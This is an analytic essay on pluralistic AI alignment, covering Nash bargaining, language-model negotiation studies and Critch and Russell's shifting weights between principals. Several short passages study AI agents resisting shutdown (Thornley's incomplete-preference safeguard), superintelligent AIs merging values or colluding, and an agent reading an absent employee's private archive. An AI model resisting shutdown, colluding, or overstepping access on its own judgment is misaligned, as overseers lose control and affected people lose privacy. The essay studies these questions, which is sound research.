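A more ambitious proposal treats lasting disagreement as the normal condition of society. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) think that much work on AI alignment depends on an "axiom of rational convergence", the assumption that rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and without bias or coercion, would eventually settle on the same correct beliefs, values or plans. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. Without the convergence axiom, the problem is how people can live together while they go on disagreeing, and disagreement no longer counts as a mistake to correct.

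Leibo and colleagues answer that people already manage this through conventions, norms and institutions. Legislators may share few values but follow the same rules of debate. People may obey a court ruling they dislike because they consider the process valid. Similarly, a driver who loses the vote on Mill Street can accept the result and campaign to reverse it. This is system stability without agreement on values, and it doesn't require outcome stability, because a later vote may reopen the street.

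They call their approach the appropriateness framework because it judges an assistant by whether its behaviour suits the setting. It has four principles. Contextual grounding means giving the assistant information about its setting, such as the place, the people's roles and the local customs. Community customisation lets each community shape the norms of the assistants it uses, within limits set by the wider society. Dynamic adaptation means the assistant keeps learning from approval and disapproval as norms change. Under polycentric governance, users, app developers, platforms and regulators each control some decisions. In the example city, a disability organisation and a cycling club could have assistants with different priorities, while the rules for deciding about streets would stay the same for both.

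Leibo and colleagues also claim that uniform alignment itself causes instability. An assistant trained only on the norms of one community will seem rude, illogical or even hostile in others. As such systems become more powerful, this could erode public trust, provoke counterproductive regulation and disrupt the cooperation needed to govern advanced AI. They add that any attempt to implement one correct set of values risks becoming coercive, because it treats dissenters as mistaken.

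The main opposing view is that reflection would bring people's values closer together. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a proposed goal for AI, is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. In the comments on the essay, one reader objected that this goal applies only where human values are coherent and doesn't impose agreement on anyone. Leibo and colleagues replied that institutions and norms shape people's values, and that people inside a culture find it very difficult to tell which of their values other cultures share. Any practical estimate of humanity's coherent values would therefore reflect the culture of whoever made it.

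This reply shows that convergence would be hard to recognise, but not that it wouldn't happen. The long history of disagreement doesn't rule out convergence either, since nobody has ever reasoned under the ideal conditions that the axiom describes. The better argument for the framework is practical, because the city has to decide about Mill Street now, whether or not its residents would agree after a century of reflection.

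Another reader worried that a patchwork of communities would have to compromise with those that consider moral atrocities an essential part of their culture. Leibo and colleagues do set limits. They say that pluralist societies defend certain procedural norms and condemn extreme acts such as war crimes, and that the provider of a base model would maintain fundamental safeguards. But somebody has to decide where the limits are, which is hard to do with confidence if, as they also argue, people can't reliably distinguish important norms from silly ones.

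The three forms of pluralism face the same problem. Somebody must decide which answers are reasonable and which perspectives a user may request, and a model that matches a population will repeat that population's harmful views in proportion to their popularity. Wu and Bodhwani also warn that a model customised for a country may reproduce its dominant norm and overlook the people there who disagree.

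Leibo and colleagues offer no data for their claim about stability. The experiments by Dierking and colleagues support one step of the argument by showing that training a model on one side of a disagreement can make it worse at serving the other. The low coverage scores suggest that many people already get replies that don't represent them. Neither result shows that these people lose trust in institutions or become less willing to accept decisions they dislike. A calm society isn't good evidence that its procedures work, either. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that people may also comply out of self-interest, habit or fear.

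Researchers could test this directly by giving some towns a standard assistant and others one that local groups could customise, then measuring how willing residents were to accept decisions that went against them. Customisation might reduce that willingness. If each group's assistant mostly repeats the group's norms, members may hear fewer objections and have less patience with a procedure that sometimes lets the other side win.

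## Negotiation among stakeholders

Residents who disagree about Mill Street could bargain instead of voting, for example by agreeing to close the street at weekends in exchange for more parking nearby. Unlike a vote, a bargain needs everyone's consent, so each party's bargaining position depends on what it will have if it refuses. The disagreement point is the set of these fallbacks, one for each party.

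### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash asked which deal two rational parties should reach. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, describes two ways to find out. One is to model the negotiation move by move. The other is to list properties that any reasonable solution should have and show that only one solution has them all. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, give the four properties, or axioms:

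- **Pareto efficiency:** the deal is Pareto-optimal.
- **Symmetry:** if the parties are in identical positions, they gain equally.
- **Scale invariance:** measuring one party's benefit in different units doesn't change the deal.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing options that the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the deal.

Together, these axioms select the deal with the largest product of gains, where a party's gain is what it gets above its fallback. To see why, find that deal and choose units in which each party's gain from it counts as 1. In these units, no available deal has gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, moving slightly towards it would increase the product, and the deal would not have been the best one after all. (This assumes that the parties can mix two deals, for instance by tossing a coin between them.)

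A larger, hypothetical problem would allow every pair of gains that adds up to 2 or less. The parties' positions in it would be identical, so symmetry and Pareto efficiency would give each a gain of 1. The real problem has only some of these options, including the deal that gives each party 1, so by the last axiom that deal must be its solution too.

Suppose two parties have ten units to divide. If talks fail, the first gets 2 and the second gets nothing. If the first party's share is a, the solution maximises

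(a − 2)(10 − a).

The product is highest at a = 6, where it is 16, compared with 15 at a = 5 and a = 7. The first party therefore gets 6 and the second gets 4, and each gains 4 over its fallback.

Maximising this product is the same as maximising ln(a − 2) + ln(10 − a), so the Nash solution is a form of concave aggregation in which each party's gain is measured from its fallback. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) accordingly treats bargaining solutions as scalarisations with a reference point. Bargaining merges the objectives into one number, but neither party's objective can be ignored, because the product is zero if either party gains nothing.

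### Where bargaining power comes from

If the first party's fallback rises from 2 to 6, the solution maximises (a − 6)(10 − a) and the first party gets 8. The second party now gets 2 instead of 4, although its needs and fallback have not changed. The formula protects each party's claim, but it also favours parties that start with more power. A party can therefore gain by improving its fallback before the talks begin, as *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) notes.

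Risk aversion also reduces a party's share. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, two agents divide a pie and get nothing if they disagree. One values its share in proportion to its size, while the other is risk-averse and values its share at the square root of its size, so each additional slice adds less value than the last. The Nash solution gives the risk-averse agent only a third of the pie. The alternative Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain, gives that agent about 38%.

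Patience also gives a party bargaining power. In the standard model of alternating offers, each delay makes any deal less valuable. If each round of delay reduces the deal's value by 1% for both parties, the party that makes the first offer gets about 50.3%, almost the equal split that Nash's axioms would give. If each round reduces the value by 10% for the first party and only 1% for the other, the first party gets about 9%.

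The Nash solution may be fair in some settings, such as between two companies with similar alternatives. But a resident who can't use a street unless the city builds a ramp has a terrible fallback, and the Nash solution doesn't correct for that because it only splits gains above the fallback.

### Good deals that nobody proposes

The axioms define which deal the parties should reach, on the assumption that they will find it. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested whether language models find it. One model played three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative requested a plan, another made the only offer, and all three voted. When approval had to be unanimous, a single no vote left every group with its fallback.

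The veto protected the groups well. Qwen3-Next-80B made 120 offers. The representatives approved all 37 that helped everyone, and the losing group's representative rejected each of the other 83. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, all at one group's expense, while only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited everyone.

However, the proposer chose a plan that benefited everyone in only 6 of 60 games, even though two of the four possible plans did so and picking at random would have succeeded about half the time. When Ali showed it how many groups would gain under each plan, the number rose to 31. The proposer already had all the payoffs, so it had apparently failed to work out which plans the others could accept.

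Training models to imitate people may not help. Singh and colleagues point out that human negotiators often accept an early deal without looking for a better one, and that models trained on their conversations learn to do the same. On two collections of human negotiations, steering a model towards the Nash solution as it generated a deal brought the deal 20 to 60 percentage points closer to that solution.

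### Training a model to reach agreement

Another approach is to train a model on its own negotiations. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-14B this way, using 1,100 invented dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposed personas. One persona might always want the cheapest option, while its counterpart wants to invest heavily in quality.

For each dilemma, the model plays one persona and a frozen copy of it plays the other. They take turns proposing solutions, and after each turn GPT-4o mini judges whether they have agreed on a concrete plan. If they agree within seven turns, the model writes up the plan and GPT-4o mini scores it from 0 to 5; otherwise, the reward is 0. The score measures "Collective Agency", an objective that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality.

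The model negotiates each dilemma eight times, and training favours the conversations that score above the average of the eight. If seven score 4 and one fails with a score of 0, the average is 3.5. The failure is about two and a half standard deviations below that, so training strongly discourages what the model said in that conversation. Training adjusts what the model says during the negotiation, not how it writes up the result.

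The single-agent comparison model was trained for the same objective, Collective Agency, but on ordinary questions and without negotiation. GPT-5.2 judged pairs of answers to 100 new dilemmas for how well they resolved the conflict. The negotiating model won 67.7% of its comparisons with the single-agent model when both always chose their most likely next word, and 72.8% when they sampled with some randomness. Against the original Qwen model, it won 57.1% and 63.0%. The single-agent model lost to the original, so training for Collective Agency without negotiation had made it worse at resolving conflicts.

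The test dilemmas resembled those in the negotiating model's training, which gave it an advantage. On open-ended questions, which were closer to the single-agent model's training, the negotiating model won only about 40% of comparisons for Collective Agency. Anantaprayoon and colleagues didn't test the parts of their method separately, so the gain may come from practising on dilemmas rather than negotiating.

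A more serious problem is that the reward does not measure how well the plan serves either persona. Both sides receive the same score, and failing to agree earns no reward. In Nash's terms, neither party has a fallback of any value, so a model could learn to give in early. During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds needed to agree fell from 2.3 to 1.9. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise.

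One example suggests that negotiation sometimes produces an agreement that leaves the conflict unresolved. A therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona's goal is to protect confidentiality, and the other's is to get justice for the prisoner. The trained model's output is a plan to guide the client to confess voluntarily. The output describes this as ensuring the prisoner's release, but it does so only if the client cooperates. If the client refuses, the therapist must still choose between confidentiality and justice for the prisoner.

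### Giving more weight to groups that disagree

*Learning to Negotiate* used invented personas, whereas *Negotiative Alignment* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025) began with 35 residents of Montreal, including wheelchair users, older people, LGBTQIA2+ people and recent immigrants. Twelve of them rated pictures of 20 streets from 1 to 4 for accessibility, inclusivity, practicality and aesthetics, first alone and then in group discussions. Seventeen ranked seven of the streets on a longer list of criteria, and their rankings exposed conflicts that the ratings had partly hidden.

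Much of the disagreement reflected residents' circumstances. Wheelchair users gave Rue de la Commune an accessibility score of 1, while LGBTQIA2+ participants gave it 3.5. Discussion cleared up misunderstandings about facts, such as whether a street had a ramp, but disagreements based on people's values or identities persisted.

Mushkani and colleagues propose a system that starts with equal weights for all groups and increases the weight of those furthest from the current consensus. In their worked example, six groups rate the inclusivity of Vivian Avenue:

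3.0, 2.0, 1.7, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.7.

The average is 2.07. The LGBTQIA2+ group, which gave the 3.0, is 0.93 away from it, which is half the sum of the six distances. The group's new weight is one-third, the midpoint between its old weight of one-sixth and its one-half share of the total distance. The weighted average then rises to 2.22 and settles near 2.20 after another round. In their own discussion, the residents gave the street 2.6.

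This weighting keeps a minority's view from being lost in the average, but it gives more weight to any group far from the average, whatever the reason. For the accessibility of Rue de la Commune, the wheelchair users' weight nearly doubles, from 0.17 to 0.32. The weight of the LGBTQIA2+ group, whose score is at the other extreme, also rises, to 0.26, so the two increases mostly cancel out and the final score is 2.38 instead of 2.47. A city that wanted to know whether wheelchair users could get down the street would do better to ask only them.

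The rule also rewards exaggeration. If the LGBTQIA2+ group had given Vivian Avenue 4 instead of 3, the simple average would have risen by 0.17, but the score after one round of reweighting would have risen by 0.35.

The prototype isn't really a negotiation, because no group can refuse the result and there is no disagreement point. Mushkani and colleagues suggest adding a bargaining rule such as Nash's, but warn that it assumes the groups bargain on equal terms, which those in their study don't. Human discussion doesn't guarantee equal terms either. In their table of results, for example, the negotiated rating for the accessibility of Rue de la Commune was 4, which was higher than any group's own rating and the opposite of what the wheelchair users had said.

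### Imagining what people would agree to

Negotiating every decision would take far too long, so Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that an AI system estimate what the people affected would have agreed to. Their ideal is the option that maximizes the product of those people's gains, as in the Nash solution. Since finding that option takes effort, the system should use whichever method of reasoning gives the highest expected product after subtracting the effort it requires. Following a rule takes little effort and is usually good enough, while simulating a negotiation makes sense when the stakes are high and the situation is unusual.

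They tested this with DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They developed their prompts on 130 cases, then used 240 in which an AI agent has to decide whether to break a rule. In the easy half, breaking the rule does a lot of harm for little benefit. In the hard half, it does little harm and benefits everyone. In one hard case, an agent needs a work email from the private archive of an employee named Chloe, who is away and unreachable. Reading it would save the team's bonuses and Chloe's own job security.

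The models answered under four sets of instructions. Those told to apply rules used few tokens and did well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. Those told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right on both, but used the most tokens. Those told to choose between the two methods used fewer tokens than the negotiators and kept most of their accuracy. Models given no guidance also used few tokens and were reasonably accurate, though less so on hard cases. The smallest model, o4-mini, benefited the most from being told to choose a method.

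It's hard to conclude much from the accuracy figures, because Levine and colleagues defined the correct answer as the one that brings mutual benefit, and the negotiation prompt tells the model to look for mutual benefit. The test shows that models can follow this method and save effort by using it selectively, but not that they can predict what real people would accept. DeepSeek R1 concluded that Chloe would consent because her job was at stake, but no real person in her position was asked, and a simulated party can't leave the negotiation.

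Levine and colleagues allow for real negotiation, especially in new situations that involve many parties. They suggest that AI agents could represent different stakeholders and present the deal they reach to a human committee, which could reject it.

### Agents that speak for stakeholders

The quality of a deal between representatives is limited by how well they represent their stakeholders. In an early study, *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) found that AI agents could do this poorly. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo agents national personas and had groups of five discuss international relations, interviewing each agent privately before and after. They excluded agents whose first answers didn't match survey data from their assigned country.

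The first speaker strongly influenced the group's decision. But first speakers with a minority view sometimes abandoned it before anyone else spoke, just because the prompt listed the other nationalities. In 3.12% of debate messages, an agent claimed a nationality other than its own. After the debate, 15.59% of agents' private opinions matched neither their original answer nor anything said in the debate. Both problems were less common when agents were instructed to collaborate rather than defend their opinions.

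Social pressure did not cause all of this drift. Even in groups that began unanimous, 29% of agents gave a different answer in the final interview, so much of the drift may have been ordinary randomness. GPT-3.5 is also long obsolete, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. Still, the study adds to the case for recording agents' private answers.

Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, developed measures that detect such failures from how the discussion unfolds. They built some agents from interviews with people involved in city planning and others from political personas, and recorded each agent's position in every round on a scale from −2 to 2.

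One measure detects domination by counting how often other agents move towards each agent's previous position, giving more weight to well-argued moves. It is 0 if all agents have equal influence and 1 if one agent has all of it. Another measure, balance, detects early agreement by comparing the largest drop in the spread of positions in a single round with the total drop. If the spread falls by the same amount in each of four rounds, the largest drop is a quarter of the total and balance is 0.75. If all the agreement comes in one round, balance is 0. Repeated swings between more and less disagreement also lower balance.

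Engagement, the average change in position weighted by the quality of the reasons given, measures imitation only indirectly. When Pitre and colleagues told agents to agree without evidence, engagement fell by 64%. A dictatorial agent worsened the domination score by 83%, and forcing agents to agree early lowered balance by 76%.

People who compared pairs of city-planning discussions preferred the one with the better combined score 72% to 75% of the time. Whether the agents reached consensus predicted people's preferences only 53% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that consensus is a poor sign of a good discussion.

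In the political discussions, groups of identical models scored 0.94 for stability, meaning that almost all agents had no reason to change their final position given everyone else's. Mixed groups scored lower for stability, at 0.78, but had better balance, at 0.20 against 0.12. The outcomes of identical groups were more stable partly because their disagreements ended sooner.

These measures suit people thinking a question through together better than they suit delegates. Engagement is low if an agent never changes its position, and Pitre and colleagues treat this as dogmatism. But an agent that represents wheelchair users might be doing its job when it refuses to give up step-free access. A delegate should be able to accept a compromise while reporting that its constituents wanted something else.

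### Bargaining with a biased agent

Some stakeholders' representatives may have aims that the others consider illegitimate. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) simulated a hospital with eight patients and too few intensive-care beds, ventilators, drugs and nursing hours. Two agents proposed allocations over three rounds. One followed an ethical theory, such as helping the worst-off first, and could consult supporting documents. The other either had no ethical instructions or favoured some demographic groups regardless of medical need. The study ran 600 debates, one for each combination of 50 sets of patients, six theories and two kinds of opponent.

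One outcome measure was the share of needs met for the worst-off patient. When the ethical agent followed John Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the worst-off, its final proposals averaged 0.668 against the neutral agent and 0.593 against the biased one. The biased agent's own final proposals averaged only 0.061 against this opponent, but 0.503 against an ethical agent that gave priority to disadvantaged patients. The opponent's arguments therefore seem to have strongly affected what the biased agent proposed.

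The ethical agent's proposals scored worse on this measure against the biased opponent than against the neutral one under all five theories for which Chaki and colleagues report results. The difference was small, but it suggests that each agent influenced the other. An agent that negotiates in good faith with a biased one may concede something it shouldn't.

Chaki and colleagues argue that fairness emerges from the negotiation, and that the joint allocation can be fairer than either agent's first proposal. But in their main results, each debate ends with two allocations, one from each agent, and these are often far apart. A hospital would still need a rule for choosing between 0.593 and 0.061. The measure is also lenient, because it counts a need as met if the patient gets any amount of the resource, even one hour of nursing.

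### After the deal

A deal by itself doesn't show what the parties disagreed about. In the ten-unit example, fallbacks of 2 and 0 lead to a split of 6 and 4, and so do fallbacks of 4 and 2. Someone who sees only the split can't tell how strong each party's position was, or whether it has changed since. A useful record would include the fallbacks, the options the parties rejected and what each one gave up.

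The negotiation in *Learning to Negotiate* ends with a single plan and its justification. The transcript could preserve the objections, but each agent sees only the last two turns, so an objection that nobody repeats soon drops out of the discussion.

Mushkani and colleagues do better, since their system logs every change in the weights and keeps calculating from the original ratings, so a group that loses can see where it lost. They also track how closely each group's stored preferences still match its original ones. On Vivian Avenue, the average match after the last round is 84%. But five of the six groups score 100% because the published code rounds the ratings to whole numbers, which makes those groups identical to the consensus from the start. The group that actually disagreed must therefore be at about 4%. A record of disagreement should report each group separately, because an average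 can conceal a result like this.

Whether a deal lasts also depends on the parties' fallbacks. The first party will keep to a 6–4 split as long as it can't get more than 6 elsewhere. If its fallback rises to 7, it will leave unless the others reopen the deal, and a new Nash bargain would give it 8.5. Refusing to reopen the deal preserves outcome stability only until the deal breaks down. But if any party can reopen it at any time, everyone has a reason to keep strengthening their fallback instead of cooperating. Reviewing the deal at fixed dates, or after specified changes, seems a sensible compromise, though none of these experiments tests it.

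In their prompt, Levine and colleagues tell the model that its answer needn't set a precedent because the parties can renegotiate when a new case arises. This makes exceptions easier to justify, perhaps too easy. Chloe can object to the next search of her archive, but she can't undo the search in which the agent read the email. If the agent regularly makes such exceptions, employees will reasonably see them as a policy they never agreed to.

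Their noise rule example works better. A town bans noise after 10 p.m., but all the neighbours of a New Year's Eve party have agreed to it. An AI system that knew this could justify an exception for that night. The rule stays in force for everyone else, and the neighbours can refuse next year.

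## One agent serving several principals over many decisions

A couple who share a household robot can't bargain over each of the thousands of decisions it makes. They have to agree beforehand how it should act when their wishes conflict, and then keep to that agreement. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers a larger case, in which two countries share one powerful AI system instead of racing to build two.

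The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic answer to how such an agent should weigh its principals. A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that a principal prefers whichever plan has the higher expected number. If the principals agree about how likely each outcome is, every Pareto-optimal plan maximises a weighted sum of their utilities,

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂,

and the weights never change. The theorem leaves the size of the weights open, so the principals still have to bargain over them.

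### A bet on the colour of a cake

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, showed that fixed weights are no longer enough when the principals have different beliefs. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

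If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to an even split.

No fixed weights can produce that result. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and an even split scores 20. Whatever the colour, Alice therefore gets everything if r is above two-thirds, Bob gets everything if it is below one-third, and they share the cake if it is in between. At exactly two-thirds, the robot could use the colour to choose between giving Alice the whole cake and splitting it evenly, but neither option lets Bob expect more than 20.

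### Why the weights have to move

Critch and Russell proved what a Pareto-optimal agent must do instead. At each step, it chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂.

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights. P₁ is the probability of all the agent's observations so far under the first principal's beliefs, given the agent's actions. E₁ is the first principal's expected utility from the action, under that principal's own beliefs. P₂ and E₂ are the same quantities for the second principal. Since E₁ and E₂ depend on what the agent will do later, the formula is recursive, and the agent's policy must be computed backwards from the last step.

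With equal starting weights, a red cake makes Alice's total weight 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 13.5, an even split scores 10, and giving it all to Bob scores 1.5. If the two had been only 60% sure of their predictions, the even split would have scored 10 and giving Alice the whole cake 9. The even split would then be the right choice because the bet would be worth only 18 to each of them.

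The proof has three steps:

1. The agent can choose between policies at random before it starts, so the set of expected results it can offer the two principals has no dents in its edge. Every Pareto-optimal policy on such an edge maximises some weighted sum of what the principals expect at the start.
2. Those weights can double as the odds of an imaginary coin toss that the agent never sees. If the coin lands Alice's way, the world works as Alice believes and only Alice's utility counts. Otherwise, Bob's beliefs and Bob's utility apply. The expected score in this imaginary world equals the weighted sum, so the same policy is best for both.
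3. An agent in the imaginary world would learn about the coin from what it observes. A red cake is nine times as likely if the coin landed Alice's way, so the odds shift towards Alice by a factor of nine. The coin also determines whose utility counts, so Alice's weight rises by the same factor.

If the principals share the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, and Harsanyi's fixed weights return.

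Critch concedes that the result is a little counterintuitive. Evidence normally changes what an agent believes, but here it also changes how much weight the agent gives each principal. If the principals insist on fixed weights, though, they turn down a deal that both of them prefer when they sign.

### From equal weights to 729 to 1

The weights can shift quickly because the factors multiply. If the robot divides a long series of cakes, and Alice and Bob make the same 90% predictions about each one, three red cakes turn equal weights into 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1 in Alice's favour. If the fourth cake is green, the ratio falls to 81 to 1, so Alice gets that cake too, although Bob predicted its colour correctly. Bob gets nothing more until the number of green cakes equals the number of red ones.

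Milder disagreements take longer to have the same effect. If Alice puts the chance of a late delivery at 55% and Bob puts it at 50%, and 550 of the next 1,000 deliveries are late, the ratio reaches about 150 to 1.

A principal can also win without predicting accurately. If half of all cakes are red, Alice and Bob are equally wrong. But an unremarkable run of 55 reds in 100 cakes would leave the ratio at 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1. Real principals would probably notice that the colours were nearly even and change their predictions. Once their predictions matched, the ratio would stop changing, but it wouldn't return to its starting value.

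So an agreement that both principals rightly considered the best available can end with one of them in control. The original contract provides for this collapse, so it happens without anyone being persuaded or outvoted.

Each principal expects 27 from the bet, or 54 in total, but a cake that goes to one person is worth only 30, compared with 40 for a cake cut in half. If red and green are equally likely, each principal will average 15 from the bet, which is less than the 20 they would get from splitting the cake. Both expect to gain from the bet, but they can't both be right. Someone who cared about both of them and had no opinion about the colour would tell them to split the cake.

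The best defence of the bet is practical, because two countries that are each confident in their own view of the future may agree to share a system only if they can bet on those views. If the alternative is an arms race, letting them bet could be worth its drawbacks.

### When the loser wants to renegotiate

Critch and Russell add the condition that the principals must still be willing to uphold the contract after its bets have been settled. After three red cakes, Bob can expect very little from the robot, so he has a good reason to unplug it or buy another one that will serve only him, if he can. The theorem applies to principals who choose a policy and then leave the agent alone. They leave the case of principals with continuing control to future work.

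Unlike Nash bargaining, the theorem doesn't account for fallbacks, so an agent that serves Alice and ignores Bob still counts as Pareto-optimal. Critch lists this among several gaps. A principal may exaggerate its fallback to get a higher starting weight, or misreport its beliefs. The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, Alice might do better to get the information from Bob, perhaps in exchange for some of her weight, than to bet against him.

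One possible remedy is to guarantee each principal a minimum share of the total weight. A minimum just above one-third would rule out the cake bet, and Alice and Bob would each expect 7 less by their own estimates. With a minimum of one-tenth, they could still bet, but the ratio of their weights could never exceed 9 to 1. After any number of red cakes, one green cake would make the weights equal, and a second would put Bob ahead. Under this minimum, both would expect slightly less at the start, but the loser would always have a reason to stay.

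### Contracts between parties with vetoes

If each principal has a veto, none can impose a loss on another. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that this arrangement is unstable too, because the parties can gain by giving up their vetoes. They call the parties subagents because the argument also applies to conflicting preferences inside one agent.

Their example has John and David sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

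| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David receive three random offers to exchange their current pizza for another, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes anchovy if they have mushroom, and David vetoes pepperoni if they have anchovy, so they can never go from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both would like to end up with pepperoni.

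A contract can fix this. John agrees not to veto a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees not to veto a move from anchovy to pepperoni. If one kind of offer is more common, the contract could favour John or David, so they can hold a lottery when they sign to decide whether each promise takes effect.

For example, suppose they start with cheese and every offer is equally likely to be any of the other four toppings. With vetoes, they end up with mushroom 6.3% of the time, pepperoni 21.9%, anchovy 14.1% and sausage 57.8%. If John's promise always takes effect and David's takes effect with a probability of two-thirds, mushroom falls to 1.6% and pepperoni rises to 26.6%, while anchovy and sausage don't change. The contract only replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni ones, so both of them gain.

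Wentworth and Lorell claim that such a contract is possible whenever a group prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. Wang's hard choice has the same pattern, since a discount on Lisbon still left it unranked against Barcelona. They conclude that groups with vetoes have an incentive to keep signing contracts until they act like a single agent with one utility function.

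The conclusion matters for AI safety because one proposed safeguard relies on agents having incomplete preferences, meaning that they can't rank some pairs of options. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) suggests training agents this way so that they stay useful without resisting being turned off. If such agents have an incentive to fill in the missing preferences, the safeguard might not last.

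#### What the argument assumes

The contract depends on John and David having the same expectations about future offers. If they don't, there may be no lottery that appeals to both, although Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might help. Either would bring back the shifting weights of Critch and Russell. John and David must also be able to bind themselves, and the bargaining must not break down. They also have to be short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign, which Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge is inconsistent. The contract model fits better if a designer or a training process sets the preferences in advance and the agent then follows them one trade at a time.

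In a reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected to this last assumption. Refusing every trade that one party dislikes is only one way to act on incomplete preferences. An agent could look ahead, see that anchovy will lead to pepperoni, and accept the anchovy for that reason. It would avoid the loss without deciding how anchovy ranks against mushroom. An agent that can't look ahead won't know that it missed anything, so the loss gives it no reason to change.

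The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. According to the first step in Critch and Russell's proof, any policy that can't be improved for one party without hurting another maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. So an agent that looks ahead well enough will act, in any one situation, as if it had a single utility function. But it can use different weights in the next situation, which an agent with complete preferences can't. Thornley's reply therefore allows some conflict to stay unresolved, at least until the agent commits to a policy for everything it might face.

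Irreversible choices are harder to handle by contract. If John and David are stranded on an island and a boat arrives with one free seat, neither will sign a contract that gives the seat to the other. They might both prefer a coin toss to a fight, but whoever loses the toss has nothing to gain by honouring the deal.

Wentworth and Lorell point out that an outsider could earn a fee by arranging these contracts for people who are blocking one another. Vetoes remain common in business and politics, which suggests the contracts are often too expensive to write or too hard to enforce.

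### Merging values

Some writers expect advanced AIs to overcome these obstacles. *Values handshakes* describes two superintelligent AIs that both know the first has a 60% chance of winning a war between them. Instead of fighting, they rewrite themselves as a single AI that holds both sets of values, weighted by each AI's strength. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives an example of the possible gains. Animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, and deep ecologists want to preserve nature. If they fight with equal chances of winning, each side can expect 50% of the value of complete victory. They could instead remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least. Each side might value that outcome at 60% of complete victory, with no risk.

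Weighting each AI's values by its strength doesn't guarantee a proportional result, however. If both AIs want as much of the universe as possible, and the merged AI maximises 0.6a + 0.4b, it will devote everything to the first AI's values, just as a weight of 0.51 led to all ten units going to objective A. The weaker AI would do better to fight a war it had a 40% chance of winning. Maximising 0.6 ln a + 0.4 ln b would divide the universe 60 to 40, so the AIs would have to agree on the shape of the function as well as the weights.

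The AIs would also have to agree on each side's odds of winning a war. If each believes it has a 70% chance, no division gives both as much as they expect from fighting, unless the war would destroy at least two-sevenths of what they are fighting over. An AI with a secret advantage may be unable to prove it has one without revealing what it is. Superhuman forecasting might narrow these disagreements, but it won't reveal what an opponent has successfully hidden.

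Repeated mergers could also dilute an objective until it hardly matters. If an AI merges five times, each time with an equally strong partner, its original objective ends up with a weight of 1/32, or about 3%.

In a published conversation (Plex and Tang), plex, who works on AI safety, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, discuss whether this would be stable. Plex uses the powerful AI Minds of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels as an example. Plex thinks these Minds keep humans safe because, although they look independent, they have something like merged values and would unite against any Mind that turned cruel. Without that unity, in plex's view, Minds that devoted fewer resources to looking after people would gradually outcompete the rest. Tang prefers many AI stewards, each bound to one community, with conflicts passed up to a slightly higher level but never all the way to the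 top. Plex doubts that limited stewards would survive competition from unlimited ones.

Plex has identified a real weakness in Tang's plan, but a merger has the opposite one. Separate stewards leave people some chance to correct a bad balance, while a merged AI has little reason to reopen its weights if human interests started with too small a share. Neither speaker offers evidence about which risk is greater, and present-day AIs can't inspect and combine their values in the way a merger requires. (They can collude without merging, which is a more immediate concern.)

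### Why fairness needs a memory

An agent that gives each principal a fixed weight treats its tenth decision like its first, even if the same principal lost the previous nine. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) argues that the fairness of a series of decisions usually depends on its history. A robot handing out doughnuts to three children can't tell whose turn it is just by looking at who is there.

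A robot without a memory could choose at random, but that is fair only on average. If it tosses a coin to decide which of two children gets each of ten doughnuts, one child will get eight or more about 11% of the time, whereas taking turns would give each child five.

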